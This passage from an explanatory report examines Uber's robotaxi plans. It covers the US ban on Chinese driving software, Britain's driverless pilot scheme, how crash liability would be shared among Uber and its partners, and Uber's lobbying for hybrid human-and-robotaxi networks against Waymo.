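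### Chinese software

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that bans automated-driving software from companies under Chinese control, starting with the 2027 model year. The department worried that connected cars could collect sensitive data or let someone interfere with them remotely.

This rule prevents Uber from bringing WeRide, Baidu or Pony.ai into its American cities on any useful scale. Uber can still work with them in the Middle East and Europe, but in the United States, where it most needs alternatives to Waymo, it has to rely on younger companies such as Nuro and Waabi. Uber's plans for London and Zagreb would also be at risk if European governments adopted a similar ban.

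### The British pilot scheme

The UK Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but the government did not expect to bring it fully into force until the second half of 2027. The government planned to let companies pilot small taxi-like services without safety operators from spring 2026. Each pilot needs a permit and, in London, the agreement of Transport for London.

The scheme affects Wayve and Baidu, Uber's two partners in London. Wayve's licensed cars still carry safety operators, and the company could use a small pilot to learn to run without them before the full system opens. But Uber probably cannot build a large driverless fleet in London before late 2027, even if Wayve's software is ready sooner.

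### Who pays after a crash?

Suppose a Lucid robotaxi with Nuro's software injures a cyclist while carrying an Uber passenger. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), an article in the Southern California Law Review, compares robotaxis to older shared services such as trains and taxis, "in which the user is not the operator". The cyclist would have little reason to sue the passenger, who was not driving.

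If a robotaxi hit a cyclist, which company was liable would depend on what went wrong. Nuro would be the main target if its software failed to recognise the cyclist, and Lucid if the brakes failed. A fleet operator could be liable for sending out a car with a dirty sensor. Uber could be liable for choosing a dangerous pickup point, or for continuing to offer the car after learning it was unsafe. The cyclist's lawyers would probably sue all of them, because the companies hold the records that show which part failed.

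The companies' contracts probably say who must reimburse whom, but a company that runs out of money can't reimburse much. In some American states, a court can make one company at fault pay the others' shares too. If a court awarded $10 million and found Uber 10 per cent at fault, Uber might owe $1 million, or much more if Lucid or Nuro could not pay. Uber is by far the richest of the three, which makes it attractive to sue.

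Owning the cars would increase Uber's legal liability. An owner normally has to insure its vehicles and keep them in safe condition, and some states also hold owners liable for accidents caused by people who drive with their permission. Courts have yet to settle how that rule applies when software is driving. Since 2005, federal law has protected companies that rent out vehicles from being liable just because they own them. A separate company that leased robotaxis to Uber might therefore avoid a claim that Uber would still face as the operator of the service. Leasing could shift the risk of a low resale price to investors but leave much of the accident risk with Uber.

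When a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018, Uber owned the car, had developed its software and employed its operator. It settled with her family within two weeks. Uber now divides those responsibilities among several companies. As a shareholder in Nuro, it would not normally be liable for that company's debts, but it could lose most of its roughly $500 million investment if a serious crash forced Nuro to close.

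British law makes it simpler for victims to get compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer generally pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Uber's newer partners will probably pay more for insurance than Waymo at first, because insurers have far less evidence about their cars.

### Does slower regulation suit Uber?

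Khosrowshahi told analysts in August that "sometimes you got to slow down to drive sustainable regulation", according to Uber's transcript. He compared robotaxis to AI data centres, which he said some companies had pushed through too quickly, causing a public backlash. He added that robotaxis in Washington must not block the streets when a presidential motorcade passes.

In its policy paper on robotaxis, *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026), Uber argues for a gradual move to hybrid networks, which use both human drivers and robotaxis. It says this would give drivers time to adapt, and people could still get a ride when a power cut or bad weather stopped the robotaxis. Drivers could also serve places that robotaxis avoid and help passengers who use folding wheelchairs. Uber estimates that 8,000 of the American cities it serves won't be suitable for robotaxis in the foreseeable future.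 It also argues that having fewer robotaxis should mean less driving without passengers.

These are real concerns, but the policy would also help Uber against Waymo. Popa (2026), in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*, argues that the policy would give Uber "a gate that every rival has to pass through". Axios reported that Uber wants to stop Waymo from getting too far ahead. Waymo's lobbying is no less self-interested. According to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026), Waymo wants a faster route to driverless services and spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying between April and June, close to what Uber spent.

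Uber's reasons justify some regulation, but not necessarily the rule it wants. A city could set a time limit for removing stalled cars, as Lurie's proposal suggests, or charge by the mile if it is worried about empty cars. Neither rule would require a robotaxi company to employ drivers or join Uber's app. The case for protecting drivers is stronger, because an 85 per cent requirement would preserve their work for a few years. But the requirement may never become law. 中财网 reported that people familiar with the Washington debate considered Uber's hybrid-network proposal unlikely to pass.

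Uber may also want slower rules only temporarily. It has so few robotaxis on its app today that it loses little from a limit on driverless trips. If its partners delivered all 120,000 vehicles, robotaxis could carry about a third of Uber's trips in the cities where they operate, by the earlier estimate. An 85 per cent requirement would then force Uber to leave many of its partners' cars idle.

Uber could make its next investments conditional on its partners publishing their mileage and crashes. This would support its case for caution without slowing anyone down. Regulators could then compare Nuro, Wayve and Zoox with Waymo, and Uber would learn sooner if it had backed an unsafe system.
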